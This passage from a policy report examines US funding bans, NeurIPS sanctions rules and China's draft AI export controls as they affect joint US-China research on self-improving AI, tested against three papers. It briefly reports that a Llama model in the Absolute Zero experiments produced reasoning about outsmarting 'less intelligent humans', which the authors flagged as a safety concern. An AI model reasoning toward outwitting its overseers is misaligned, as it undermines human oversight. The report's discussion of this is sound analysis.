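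Congress then blocked the rule through a temporary spending law. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, the House by 370 to 48 on September 1, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The House had earlier passed a version without the block. Many members presumably voted for the law to keep the government open, so the margins don't measure opposition to the rule. But Kovac reported significant resistance from both parties in *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*.

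Section 157 of the law bars OMB from issuing or finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11. On November 16, Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) reported that an extension was still undecided. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a campaign page online in early December, says that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. If the block lapses, section 200.220 will not take effect automatically, because OMB will still have to publish a final rule. OMB could change the text in response to the comments, and opponents could challenge the final rule in court.

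The block names OMB but not the agencies that award the grants. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026), written for Stand Up for Science, reports that several agencies have already put parts of the proposal into their own policies and award terms, including new limits on international collaboration. NSF, by contrast, removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its draft grant rules after reviewing thousands of comments, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). This change may not affect NSF's ban on listed institutions, which NSF announced separately.

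AIBS wants Congress to extend the block and make clear that it also applies to the agencies. Otherwise, an agency could ban Chinese partners in the terms of a new grant while OMB's own ban was still on hold.

### The bills on listed institutions

The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would apply a single list-based ban to all federally funded research. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 4525, on May 14, 2026. Representative John Moolenaar introduced the House version, H.R. 8901, five days later. Both would bar people working under a federal award from using its funds to collaborate with a listed organization, or with an individual "associated with" one.

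This wording is broader than NSF's, which refers to a listed organization's employees. A doctoral student at Fudan may not be an employee but is plainly associated with the university. A retired professor or someone with an honorary title might also count as associated, since neither text defines the term.

Both texts specify that co-authorship is a form of collaboration, which NSF left unclear, but they cover only activities "conducted as part of a federally funded research award". A professor with an NSF grant could therefore still legally co-author a privately funded paper with a colleague at Fudan. Zhang describes the House bill as barring researchers from working with listed organizations while they hold a federal grant, which is broader than the bill's text.

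The two versions name the same 14 lists but describe some of them differently. For the Section 1286 list, the Senate text refers to Chinese academic institutions, which seems to leave out the Russian and Iranian ones on the published list. The House text refers to universities and other entities that support or have ties to China's military-civil fusion strategy. The Defense Department can also list an institution for other problematic activity, so a university listed over a talent program might argue that the House ban did not apply.

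The Senate drafters also seem to have corrected a mistake. One of the lists in the House text, from the Federal Communications Commission, consists of equipment and services, which cannot co-author papers. The Senate text refers instead to the companies that provide them. Both versions define "National Laboratory" but never use the term, perhaps because the drafters cut a provision or planned to add one.

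Each text ends its lists with a clause that would extend the ban to any other list that the president or the secretary of commerce, defense or the treasury uses to restrict transactions for reasons of national security, foreign policy or human rights. Officials could therefore widen the ban without a vote in Congress.

The bills allow broader exceptions than OMB's rule. An agency head could waive the ban if doing so was necessary to advance national security, or if the joint work was essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that researchers could not reasonably achieve without it. The agency head could accept some risk for that benefit, but would have to give Congress the recipient's name and the justification within 30 days.

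Neither text sets a start date, exempts existing grants or specifies a penalty. The White House science office would write the guidance on compliance and enforcement.

For the Ohio professor with both NSF and company funding, the bills and OMB's rule would differ most over Tsinghua:

| Project | Allowed under section 200.220? | Allowed under the bills? |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded, with Shanghai Jiao Tong | Only with an exception | Only with a waiver |
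| NSF-funded, with Tsinghua | Only with an exception | Yes, unless the partner is on a list |
| NSF-funded, with a private Chinese company on no list | Unclear | Yes |
| Company-funded, with either university | Yes, if no federal money supports it | Yes, if it is not part of a federal award |

### Bills that would reach private funding

The SAFE Research Act would have prohibited all federal agencies from funding researchers who collaborate with "hostile foreign entities" or "foreign-adversary-controlled entities", according to the AAU article *House Passes FY26 NDAA* (Agarwal, 2025). As described, the Act could have cost a professor who worked with Tsinghua on a privately funded project their federal support for unrelated research, including an NSF grant.

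AAU argued that the definitions were so broad that universities would have to end their work with many foreign institutions to keep their federal funding. Congressional negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which the House passed on December 10, 2025. But they did extend the Defense Department's narrower ban on work with institutions on the Section 1286 list, as AAU had asked.

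In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit trade in AI technology between the United States and China. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with certain Chinese organizations. The bans would apply even to companies and researchers that receive no federal funding.

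Hawley's bill is also the only one of these measures specifically about AI. Read literally, its import ban could make it illegal to download Chinese models such as Qwen. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Like the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The arguments for and against a broad ban

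Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* presents experts on both sides of the debate over scientific work with China. OMB argues that a broad ban would stop grantees from getting around existing restrictions through "the structure of funding mechanisms or cost allocation practices". A professor could otherwise drop a Chinese partner from a NASA project and continue the same work with NIH money.

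Supporters' better argument is that a ban on the whole country, unlike a list of universities, does not depend on officials discovering military ties in time. Officials can list a university only after they discover its ties, and by then American partners may have shared years of unpublished work. The Defense Department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list only in July 2026, though whatever made them risky partners began earlier.

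Aghion and colleagues' study of researchers in China who lost American co-authors also suggests that Chinese laboratories gain more from joint work than they could from published papers alone. A supporter of the ban could conclude that ending collaboration would slow a rival down even if every result remained public.

Unpublished know-how also flows from China to the United States. The Quincy Institute argues that it is "gravely outdated" to think the United States can protect its lead by closing off joint research, because China is now a scientific leader too. In its view, American scientists would lose access to Chinese research under a blanket ban and find it harder to see what is happening there. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times also predict that the restrictions will not cripple Chinese science and may backfire, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious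 interest in publishing that view.

A ban would mainly deprive American AI researchers of their Chinese collaborators' unpublished know-how, the same kind of knowledge that supporters of a ban worry about reaching China. Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about which country gains more from the exchange, and that has probably changed as Chinese research has improved.

Studies of the China Initiative years found losses in both countries but did not establish which country lost more. OMB's regulatory analysis does little to resolve this, because it predicts modest administrative costs and describes the expected benefits only qualitatively.

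Officials could also continue to judge projects individually, as the NIH does with most foreign ties. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes that scientists, research security officers and government representatives agree on risk categories for joint work, including one for projects too dangerous to pursue. Researchers could then rely on shared standards instead of vague federal warnings.

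That would be more precise than a ban, but it would rely on scientists to monitor a system that decides whether their own projects can go ahead. Self-improvement research would also be hard to classify. A method that lets a language model write its own training problems has no obvious military use, but it could speed up many kinds of research, including military research. Whoever sets the categories would have to decide whether that possibility was enough to disqualify a project.

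## Conference sanctions rules and China's own limits on AI exchange

The conditions on federal grants do not apply to a joint paper funded by an American company. US sanctions law can still keep the paper out of a conference, and Chinese export rules may soon limit what the Chinese authors can send their American colleagues while writing it.

### How sanctions law reaches a conference

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so it cannot legally provide services to anyone on the Treasury Department's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. The conference therefore rejects submissions from listed organizations and from anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with one. One author from a listed company would presumably make a joint paper ineligible, whoever paid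 for the research.

The main US sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has an exemption for information and informational materials, including publications. An American can therefore read or buy a finished paper by a sanctioned author. The Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption to finished works but not to help with improving them, so it may not cover peer review.

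In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. This let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and three other countries. But the ruling was about authors in particular countries, while the SDN list names organizations and people, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the 2004 decision. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

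### The NeurIPS dispute

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Until then, the conference had turned away only organizations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, according to Baptista's news agency report. The handbook linked to a government search tool that also covered less severe sanctions lists. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found dozens of Chinese organizations in the tool, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

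Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated organization, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026), dated March 27. It also said that papers at the conference would no longer count as representative achievements when scientists applied for its project funding. But CAST would still recognize the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies had evaluated them fairly.

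Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers for the conference. At least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

NeurIPS backed down on March 27, the same day as CAST's statement. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and acknowledged that the search tool covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS was legally required to follow. It replaced the link to the tool with a link to the SDN list. A university on the Entity List or the Section 1286 list can therefore submit papers as before, unless it is also an SDN or affiliated with one.

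The threatened boycott probably sped up the correction, since about two-fifths of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample worked in China. But if the link was a mistake, NeurIPS had good reason to fix it anyway. CAST does not appear to have withdrawn its statement. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and its tutorial chairs include a Peking University researcher.

The remaining rule should affect few joint papers. It covers only the services NeurIPS provides to authors, so even those the conference rejects can post their work online.

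### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones.

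The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The final version could take effect with little warning, because the ministries put the catalogue's previous revision into force on the day they published it, July 15, 2025.

The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington. Both could be true, since the controls apply to every destination but matter most where a rival might use the technology.

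The table lists the main items on models, agents and security. It is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters and a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). "Core data" and "important data" are grades in China's data security law, and core data is the more sensitive of the two.

| | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Those trained on important data and then offered as a service; the core technology of very large or leading models |
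| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Agent technology above set performance levels |
| Security | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

A model counts as very large or leading if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters
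- It ranks among the world's ten most capable models

Academic experiments are usually far below the first two thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model is trained on. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²²,

or about one part in 2,400 of the threshold.

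According to 荣, three models from leading Chinese companies have more than 2 trillion parameters each: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. A model's "core technology" presumably includes its training methods as well as its finished parameters. If so, an unpublished method for making Qwen3.8-Max write its own training problems would need a license, but the same method tried only on a small university model would not.

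The agent thresholds are easier for a small group to reach. According to 荣, one covers agents that can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, break a task down with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of the subtasks. If each subtask succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent would finish all 20 about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent that runs machine-learning experiments could plausibly meet this threshold without being built on a huge model. Other thresholds cover systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once or can use at least 200 outside tools.

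These percentages depend heavily on the tasks an agent is tested on, and the top-ten ranking will change as companies release new models. Exporters still have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. A university without an export-control lawyer may find it safer to assume that an advanced agent is covered.

### The interim registration duty

Since October 16, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, Chinese exporters must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports they had already begun. The rule applies when an exporter transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The exporter must report the recipient, the destination, the technology's intended use, and the value of the deal.

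The condition about foreign control fits Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that it had ended the deal and was operating independently again. 荣 argues that this case helped shape the new controls.

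So far, registration does not seem to have delayed open releases. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released technology openly and licensed it for use overseas, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The account has an interest in making the policy look painless, and these two prominent companies may have had more help than a university laboratory would get.

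### What a Chinese co-author could share

The interim rules do not clearly require registration for emailing an unfinished draft to a colleague in the United States, because nothing is sold or licensed. They might require it for a formal agreement between two laboratories to license unpublished code.

The final controls could cover informal sharing too. The ministry says the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and an email with unpublished code could meet that test. But the ministry proposes automatic licenses for some exports, including joint research that uses overseas resources and the open release of AI technology. It expects approval to be almost immediate.

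A joint project run on American computers would probably qualify as research using overseas resources. A project run only on computers in Shanghai is less certain to qualify, unless the American co-author's own work counts as a resource. Even if the license were automatic, the Chinese researcher would have to apply for it, presumably naming the American partner.

| What the Chinese co-author shares | Before publication | After publication |
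|---|---|---|
| A training method tried only on small models | No license needed | No license needed |
| The training method of a very large or leading model | License needed, perhaps automatic for joint research | Exempt, if the paper or open release describes it |
| An agent above the performance thresholds | License needed, perhaps automatic for joint research | Exempt, if the paper or open release includes it |
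| AI that generates malicious code | Prohibited | Exempt, but the first release might itself be a prohibited export |
| Online access to a restricted model | No license needed | No license needed |

Online access is exempt because the user receives only the model's answers. Installing a restricted model on a foreign partner's servers would count as an export, but a Chinese company that installs one on its own overseas cloud may get an automatic license.

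China's exemption for published work covers technology that has already become public through a paper or an open-source release. The US exclusion for fundamental research also covers results that researchers intend to publish. A researcher might therefore need no license to send an unpublished method from Pittsburgh to Shanghai, but need one to send the same method from Shanghai to Pittsburgh.

Publication also exempts only the published material from China's controls. A company that releases a model's parameters may keep its training code and failed experiments private, and these would remain restricted if they were part of the model's core technology. China's controls would therefore apply to much the same unpublished know-how that American officials want to keep in the United States.

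### Travel by Chinese researchers

CAST's decision on NeurIPS is a mild official limit on travel, since researchers can still go if their university or company pays. 荣 describes the State Council rules on overseas investment, in force since July 1, 2026, as controlling AI companies' physical moves abroad and the ownership of their shares. Those rules therefore seem to be aimed at future cases like Manus rather than at professors attending conferences.

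Press reports describe stronger measures that the Chinese government has not published as rules. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people these measures affected or whether they extended to universities. If they were widespread, they would do more than a licensing rule to stop researchers from sharing in conversation what they leave out of their papers.

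### Where the two countries' rules meet

American funding bans depend mainly on who the partner is and who pays, while China's draft rules depend on the technology. The draft rules would apply to a private project with an American company as well as one with a university. Joint work has to satisfy both countries' rules, so together they can block more of it than either would alone.

US and Chinese controls overlap most clearly on hardware. The United States controls the export of advanced chip technology to China, and China's draft rules cover the design of AI processors and the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters. An American and a Chinese research group exchanging unpublished chip designs could need a license in each direction.

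Suppose instead that the professor in Ohio uses an NSF grant to test self-written training problems on a small model with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong. China's draft would let them share everything, but NSF's announced ban would prohibit the collaboration even if they published the results, because it applies to working with the colleague rather than to releasing findings.

The restriction would come from China instead if a US company paid for the work and the partner were an unlisted Chinese company with a closed model of more than 2 trillion parameters. The American funding bans would not apply, and US export controls do not stop an American from receiving Chinese technology. But the Chinese company would need a license before explaining how it trained the model, unless it published the method first.

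## Three joint papers on self-improving AI, tested against the rules

Three papers on self-improving AI each involve a different kind of Chinese partner. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with two authors at Pennsylvania State University. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes from three American universities and the Seattle laboratory of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) has 27 authors, four of them at Chinese universities that the Defense Department has since listed.

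All the institutions behind R-Zero are in the United States, so the paper is joint only if the Seattle laboratory counts as Chinese because of its parent company. A paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be the reverse case, since that laboratory is in China but has an American owner. A count based on location would leave out R-Zero, but research security rules can depend on who owns a laboratory.

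These papers came out as preprints between May and August 2025, before most of the bans existed, and nothing in them suggests that an author broke a rule. The test is hypothetical and applies today's rules as if the same people, with the same employers, were beginning the same projects in December 2026. The papers were chosen for variety, so they can't show how common each situation is.

### A model that writes and solves its own exercises

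In Absolute Zero, a single language model writes programming exercises and then tries to solve them. Most exercises consist of a short program, an input and an output, with one part hidden. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, and the output is 9, the model has to find the input, 4. In other exercises, it is given several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. It started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

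A computer runs each new program twice. It discards the program if it crashes, uses software packages that could damage the system, or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key. The model then attempts the exercise several times. If a share *r* of the attempts succeed, the reward for writing the exercise is

1 − *r* if 0 < *r* < 1, and 0 if *r* is 0 or 1.

With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 if the model solves the exercise once and 0.125 if it solves it seven times. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the exercise, because there is little to learn from it. Training uses these rewards, and separate rewards for correct answers, to update the same model in both roles.

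Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specializes in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. Most of the gain was in mathematics (from 23.9 to 39.1 percent), although all the training exercises were about code.

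The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. Qwen had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. The method worked less well on a weaker model, Meta's Llama 3.1, which improved from 16.0 to 19.2 percent. An existing method that used human-selected problems improved Llama more.

Learning to write better exercises helped the model less than learning to solve them. In a test on the general version of Qwen2.5, the average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4 percent when the model learned only to solve exercises, and to 46.8 percent when it also learned to write them. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from practice alone. The part of the method that lets the model direct its own training contributed the least, which is relevant to the worry about runaway self-improvement.

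The Llama version produced worrying reasoning several times, including a passage about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few strange passages are poor evidence that the model had a plan, but Zhao and colleagues flagged them and acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage such a system safely. They released their code, models and training logs, and later presented *Absolute Zero* at NeurIPS 2025.

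### Two copies of a model that train each other

R-Zero applies a similar idea to mathematics, but without a computer to check the answers. It starts with two copies of one model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. The method treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's basic reward is

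1 − 2|*p* − ½|.

The reward is greatest, at 1, when five of the ten answers agree, and falls to 0.2 when nine do. The Challenger loses some of the reward if its questions are too similar to one another. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains only on those where between three and seven answers agreed. The next round begins with the improved Solver, so the Challenger has to write harder questions.

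Huang and colleagues tried this on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In their main results table, its average mathematics score rose from 42.57 to 49.93 after three rounds, and its general reasoning score rose from 26.34 to 31.15. These are gains of 7.36 and 4.81 points, but the gains in the abstract are 6.49 and 7.54, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

The method's weakness is that the most common answer can be wrong. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check samples of the questions. Of the answers that the method treated as correct, 79 percent were correct in the first round and 63 percent in the third. The model's performance dropped sharply in the fourth round, and the performance of the smallest model they tested began to decline after the first round.

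Wrong training answers may not fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when about 71 percent of its training answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49 percent of its answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output gradually loses variety and amplifies its own biases. Larger models improved for longer, but none of those tested kept improving indefinitely.

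They released their code, and Huang and colleagues published the paper in 2026 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

### A survey of the field

In the third paper, Gao and colleagues try to organize a new and scattered field. They train no model and present no test results. They define a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own parameters, context (such as its memory), tools or structure in response to its experience, to do better in future. The change must last, and the agent must do some exploring of its own.

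They write this as

*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′,

where Π is the current agent system, τ is a record of what it did, *r* is the feedback it received and Π′ is the changed system. In Absolute Zero, τ would be the exercises and attempts, *r* the rewards and Π′ the retrained model.

This definition is narrower than the one for self-improvement research in general. It excludes ordinary distillation, in which one model learns from another's output regardless of its own past mistakes. It would therefore probably also exclude a laboratory's use of one model to clean the training data for the next. But Gao and colleagues also discuss early and partial methods, because they regard fully autonomous self-evolution as a goal rather than the current norm.

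The authors come from eight universities in the United States, four in mainland China, two in Hong Kong and one each in Australia and Britain. Two of them, Yiran Wu and Qingyun Wu of Penn State, also worked on Absolute Zero.

### Who paid, and who was listed

No funding acknowledgment appears on the title pages of the three papers or in the main text of the two experimental preprints. Researchers normally acknowledge federal grants, so this is weak evidence that no federal money was involved. If companies or the universities paid for everything, the funding bans would not apply to any of these projects. The test is more informative if one assumes that a federal grant paid for the American university authors' work.

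The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* include neither BIGAI nor Tsinghua as a whole, but they do include one part of Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy. According to UC Irvine (2025), the Defense Department added this policy center in June 2025, a month after the Absolute Zero preprint. Authors who work on AI elsewhere at Tsinghua are not employed by the center. If they worked at Beihang University or Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, also in Beijing, their employer would be on the list.

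The Defense Department put Tencent on its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, seven months before R-Zero appeared. The next version of the list came out on June 8, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). It removed ten companies, presumably not including Tencent.

It is less clear whether Tencent's entry extends to its Seattle laboratory. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues report in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) that the 65 additions to the 2026 list included 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries. There would be less need to name subsidiaries if a parent's entry automatically covered them. But a funder that wants to keep its money away from Tencent is unlikely to accept a separate American company as a way around the rule.

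Three of the survey's authors list Shanghai Jiao Tong University as an affiliation, one of them together with the University of Michigan, and a fourth lists Fudan University. Neither Chinese university was on the Section 1286 list when the preprint came out in July 2025, but both have been on it since July 23, 2026.

### How the rules would apply

The table assumes a new project with the same authors and a federal grant to the American universities. For each ban, the grant comes from the agency the ban applies to.

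| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the Chinese partner listed at publication?** | Not on the Section 1286 list | Tencent was; its Seattle laboratory is unclear | Not on the Section 1286 list |
| **Is it listed now?** | Not on the Section 1286 list | Probably unchanged | Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan are |
| **Talent-program ban (in force)** | Not triggered by co-authorship | Not triggered by an ordinary internship | Not triggered by co-authorship |
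| **Disclosure (in force)** | The joint project and significant in-kind support | The same, plus any Tencent appointment | The joint project, if it takes up a professor's research time |
| **Defense Department ban (in force)** | Would not apply | Would probably apply | Would apply |
| **NSF policy (announced, partly implemented)** | Would not apply | Would probably apply | Would apply |
| **OMB rule (proposed, blocked until December 11)** | Would apply, unless the agency made an exception | Would probably apply | Would apply, unless the agency made an exception |
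| **US export license for the results** | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The author lists don't show whether anyone has a contract with a foreign talent program, and co-writing a paper does not create one. R-Zero comes closest to raising the issue, because three authors list both Tencent and an American university. They were presumably doctoral students on internships. Tencent is based in China and an intern's pay is compensation, but the arrangement would be malign only if the contract contained one of the nine prohibited features. Students don't usually have to certify anything, though a professor with a similar post at Tencent would.

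Disclosure rules could apply to all three projects without stopping any of them. If Tsinghua or BIGAI supplied most of the computing for a joint project, a Penn State professor might have to report it as in-kind support. A professor at Washington University in St. Louis might likewise have to report the use of Tencent's computers, or the work of student researchers whom Tencent paid. The survey needed little equipment, so the professor would mainly have to report their own time.

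The Defense Department's ban under Section 238 of the defense act would cover the survey but not R-Zero, because Tencent is not on the Section 1286 list. According to the Department of War, the ban follows the most recent version of that list, so the survey's status changed on July 23, 2026, although nothing about the work had changed. The department's wider decision matrix could cover both papers.

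NSF's policy also applies to employees of listed institutions, who may be hard to identify among these authors. The author with links to both Shanghai Jiao Tong and Michigan could be employed by either university, both or neither. Some authors at listed universities may also be students. A title page lists affiliations but doesn't show who employs each author, so an American university would have to ask them.

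When the three papers came out, list-based bans would have affected at most one of them, R-Zero. The CHIPS and Science Act's restriction on Section 1260H companies could have been a problem even in August 2025 if an award from NSF's technology directorate had paid for part of the work. An award from NSF's computer science directorate would not have raised the issue.

NSF's newer policy would extend the restriction to the whole agency, but its final form is uncertain. McKenzie (2026) reported on December 4, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that the agency still faced calls to revise its research security policies. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF has for now abandoned its plan to align its grant rules with OMB's proposal. A Penn State group with an NSF grant could therefore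 repeat Absolute Zero today without meeting OMB's conditions.

OMB's rule would change that, because Tsinghua is a public university in a covered country. The rule would also apply to the survey, whose Chinese partners include several public universities. The Hong Kong universities would probably count too, since the Commerce Department's designation of China as a foreign adversary includes Hong Kong. Tencent's case would depend on whether the Section 1260H list is one of the rule's disqualifying lists, and again on the status of the Seattle laboratory.

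The Wolf Amendment could already block a project like Absolute Zero if NASA funded it, because every institution involved is American or Chinese. The survey also involved researchers in Sydney and Edinburgh, so a NASA-funded group doing similar work could argue that its project is multilateral.

The fundamental research exclusion would cover the results of all three projects, including Tencent's, but not any methods the company decided to keep to itself. Even an unpublished method for training a small language model is unlikely to require a US license.

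China's draft controls would probably not stop the experimental projects either. The largest model in the two papers had 14 billion parameters, which is 0.7 percent of the draft's 2-trillion-parameter threshold for a very large model.

Both experimental papers also use Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the June 2026 additions to the Section 1260H list include some of China's largest e-commerce and AI companies. It is still unclear whether the Defense Department's equipment rule covers downloaded models. If it does, a project that uses a listed company's base model could break the rule even if it has no Chinese co-authors.

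### What the rules would have changed

The bans on listed institutions would probably not have affected Absolute Zero. OMB's rule would have forced the two Penn State authors to find other funding, obtain an exception or leave. If they had left, nine of the eleven authors would have remained, including both corresponding authors, who are in Beijing. The model came from a Chinese company and anyone could download it. A similar paper would therefore probably have appeared without an American institution on its title page.

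Without its two Penn State authors, the paper might have been weaker or come out later. They were two of eleven authors, an 18 percent share if all contributed equally. Aghion and colleagues found that researchers in China who lost an American co-author lost about four times that person's share of the work, which here would be nearly three-quarters of a paper. But that figure is an average across many fields and cannot show how much this project depended on Penn State.

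The American side would have lost early access to the results and the experience of running the project. It would have lost less know-how than usual, though, because Zhao and colleagues released their training logs and described several ideas that had not worked. Readers anywhere, including Pennsylvania and Moscow, could learn about these failures without having a colleague in Beijing.

For R-Zero, a ban would mainly have changed the role of the American universities. Eight of the nine authors list Tencent as an affiliation, so the company could have done most of the work alone. The ninth, Jiaxin Huang of Washington University, lists only a university. If NSF or the Defense Department had been funding Washington University's part of the project, the university would have had to use other money or withdraw.

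The NSF policy bans support from listed organizations whatever the topic, so it could also have affected the university's other research. A professor who wanted Tencent to pay for experiments might have had to give up an NSF grant on an unrelated topic. Doctoral students could probably still have interned at Tencent, as long as the grant did not pay them for the same work.

Supporters of the policy could reasonably say that this is its purpose, since American taxpayers have little reason to subsidize research for a company that the Defense Department considers a Chinese military company. But ending the subsidy would not close the Seattle laboratory or stop it from hiring American-trained researchers, or from sharing work with headquarters in Shenzhen if no export license is needed. If the universities had withdrawn, Tencent would still have had the method, and the universities' researchers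 would have had to learn about it from the paper.

Such a withdrawal also harms safety if it makes publication less likely. The decline after several rounds is one of R-Zero's most useful findings because it shows how this kind of self-training can fail. University researchers usually need publications more than companies do, so their involvement gives a company a reason to publish work it might otherwise keep private. There is no evidence that this happened here, and Tencent's researchers may have wanted to publish anyway.

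The rules would have disrupted the survey most, although it contains the least secret knowledge. Its authors could have dropped the four people at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan, or kept federal money out of the project. The second option could be hard, even though reading and categorizing papers costs little. Federal grants often pay students' stipends and part of professors' salaries, and a university would have to show that no grant-funded time went into the survey.

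Some universities might not want to take that risk. The University of Illinois, where three of the survey's authors work, responded to the July update by telling its researchers to exercise extreme caution before starting, continuing or expanding collaborations, even informal ones, with the newly listed institutions. If the same team wanted to write an updated edition, it might be easiest to leave out the four authors, or for the Illinois authors to drop out. Neither would keep much from China, because the survey covers work that was already public. Either could make the American authors less aware of what Chinese groups are doing, especially if the four knew about projects that had received little attention abroad.

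Once the methods were public, researchers outside the original teams extended them. *SPADE* (2026) has a model create practice environments, guided by a record of earlier ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) stores the recurring causes of a model's errors and uses them to write new questions. *LongZero* (2026) applies training without human-written data to reasoning over long texts. If a ban had prevented or delayed the two experimental papers, it could have slowed work of this kind in both countries. But a ban that only removed the American authors from the title page would have left later researchers with much the same methods to build on.

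## How much self-improvement research the rules can reach

The American rules treated Absolute Zero, R-Zero and the survey according to who paid for the work, who employed the co-authors and what the researchers had to disclose. The papers' focus on self-improving AI made no difference.

### What triggers each measure

| Measure | Trigger | Self-improvement research outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Talent-program ban and disclosure rules | A federal grant or application, together with foreign posts, support or contracts | Work by researchers with no federal funding; disclosed work on permitted terms |
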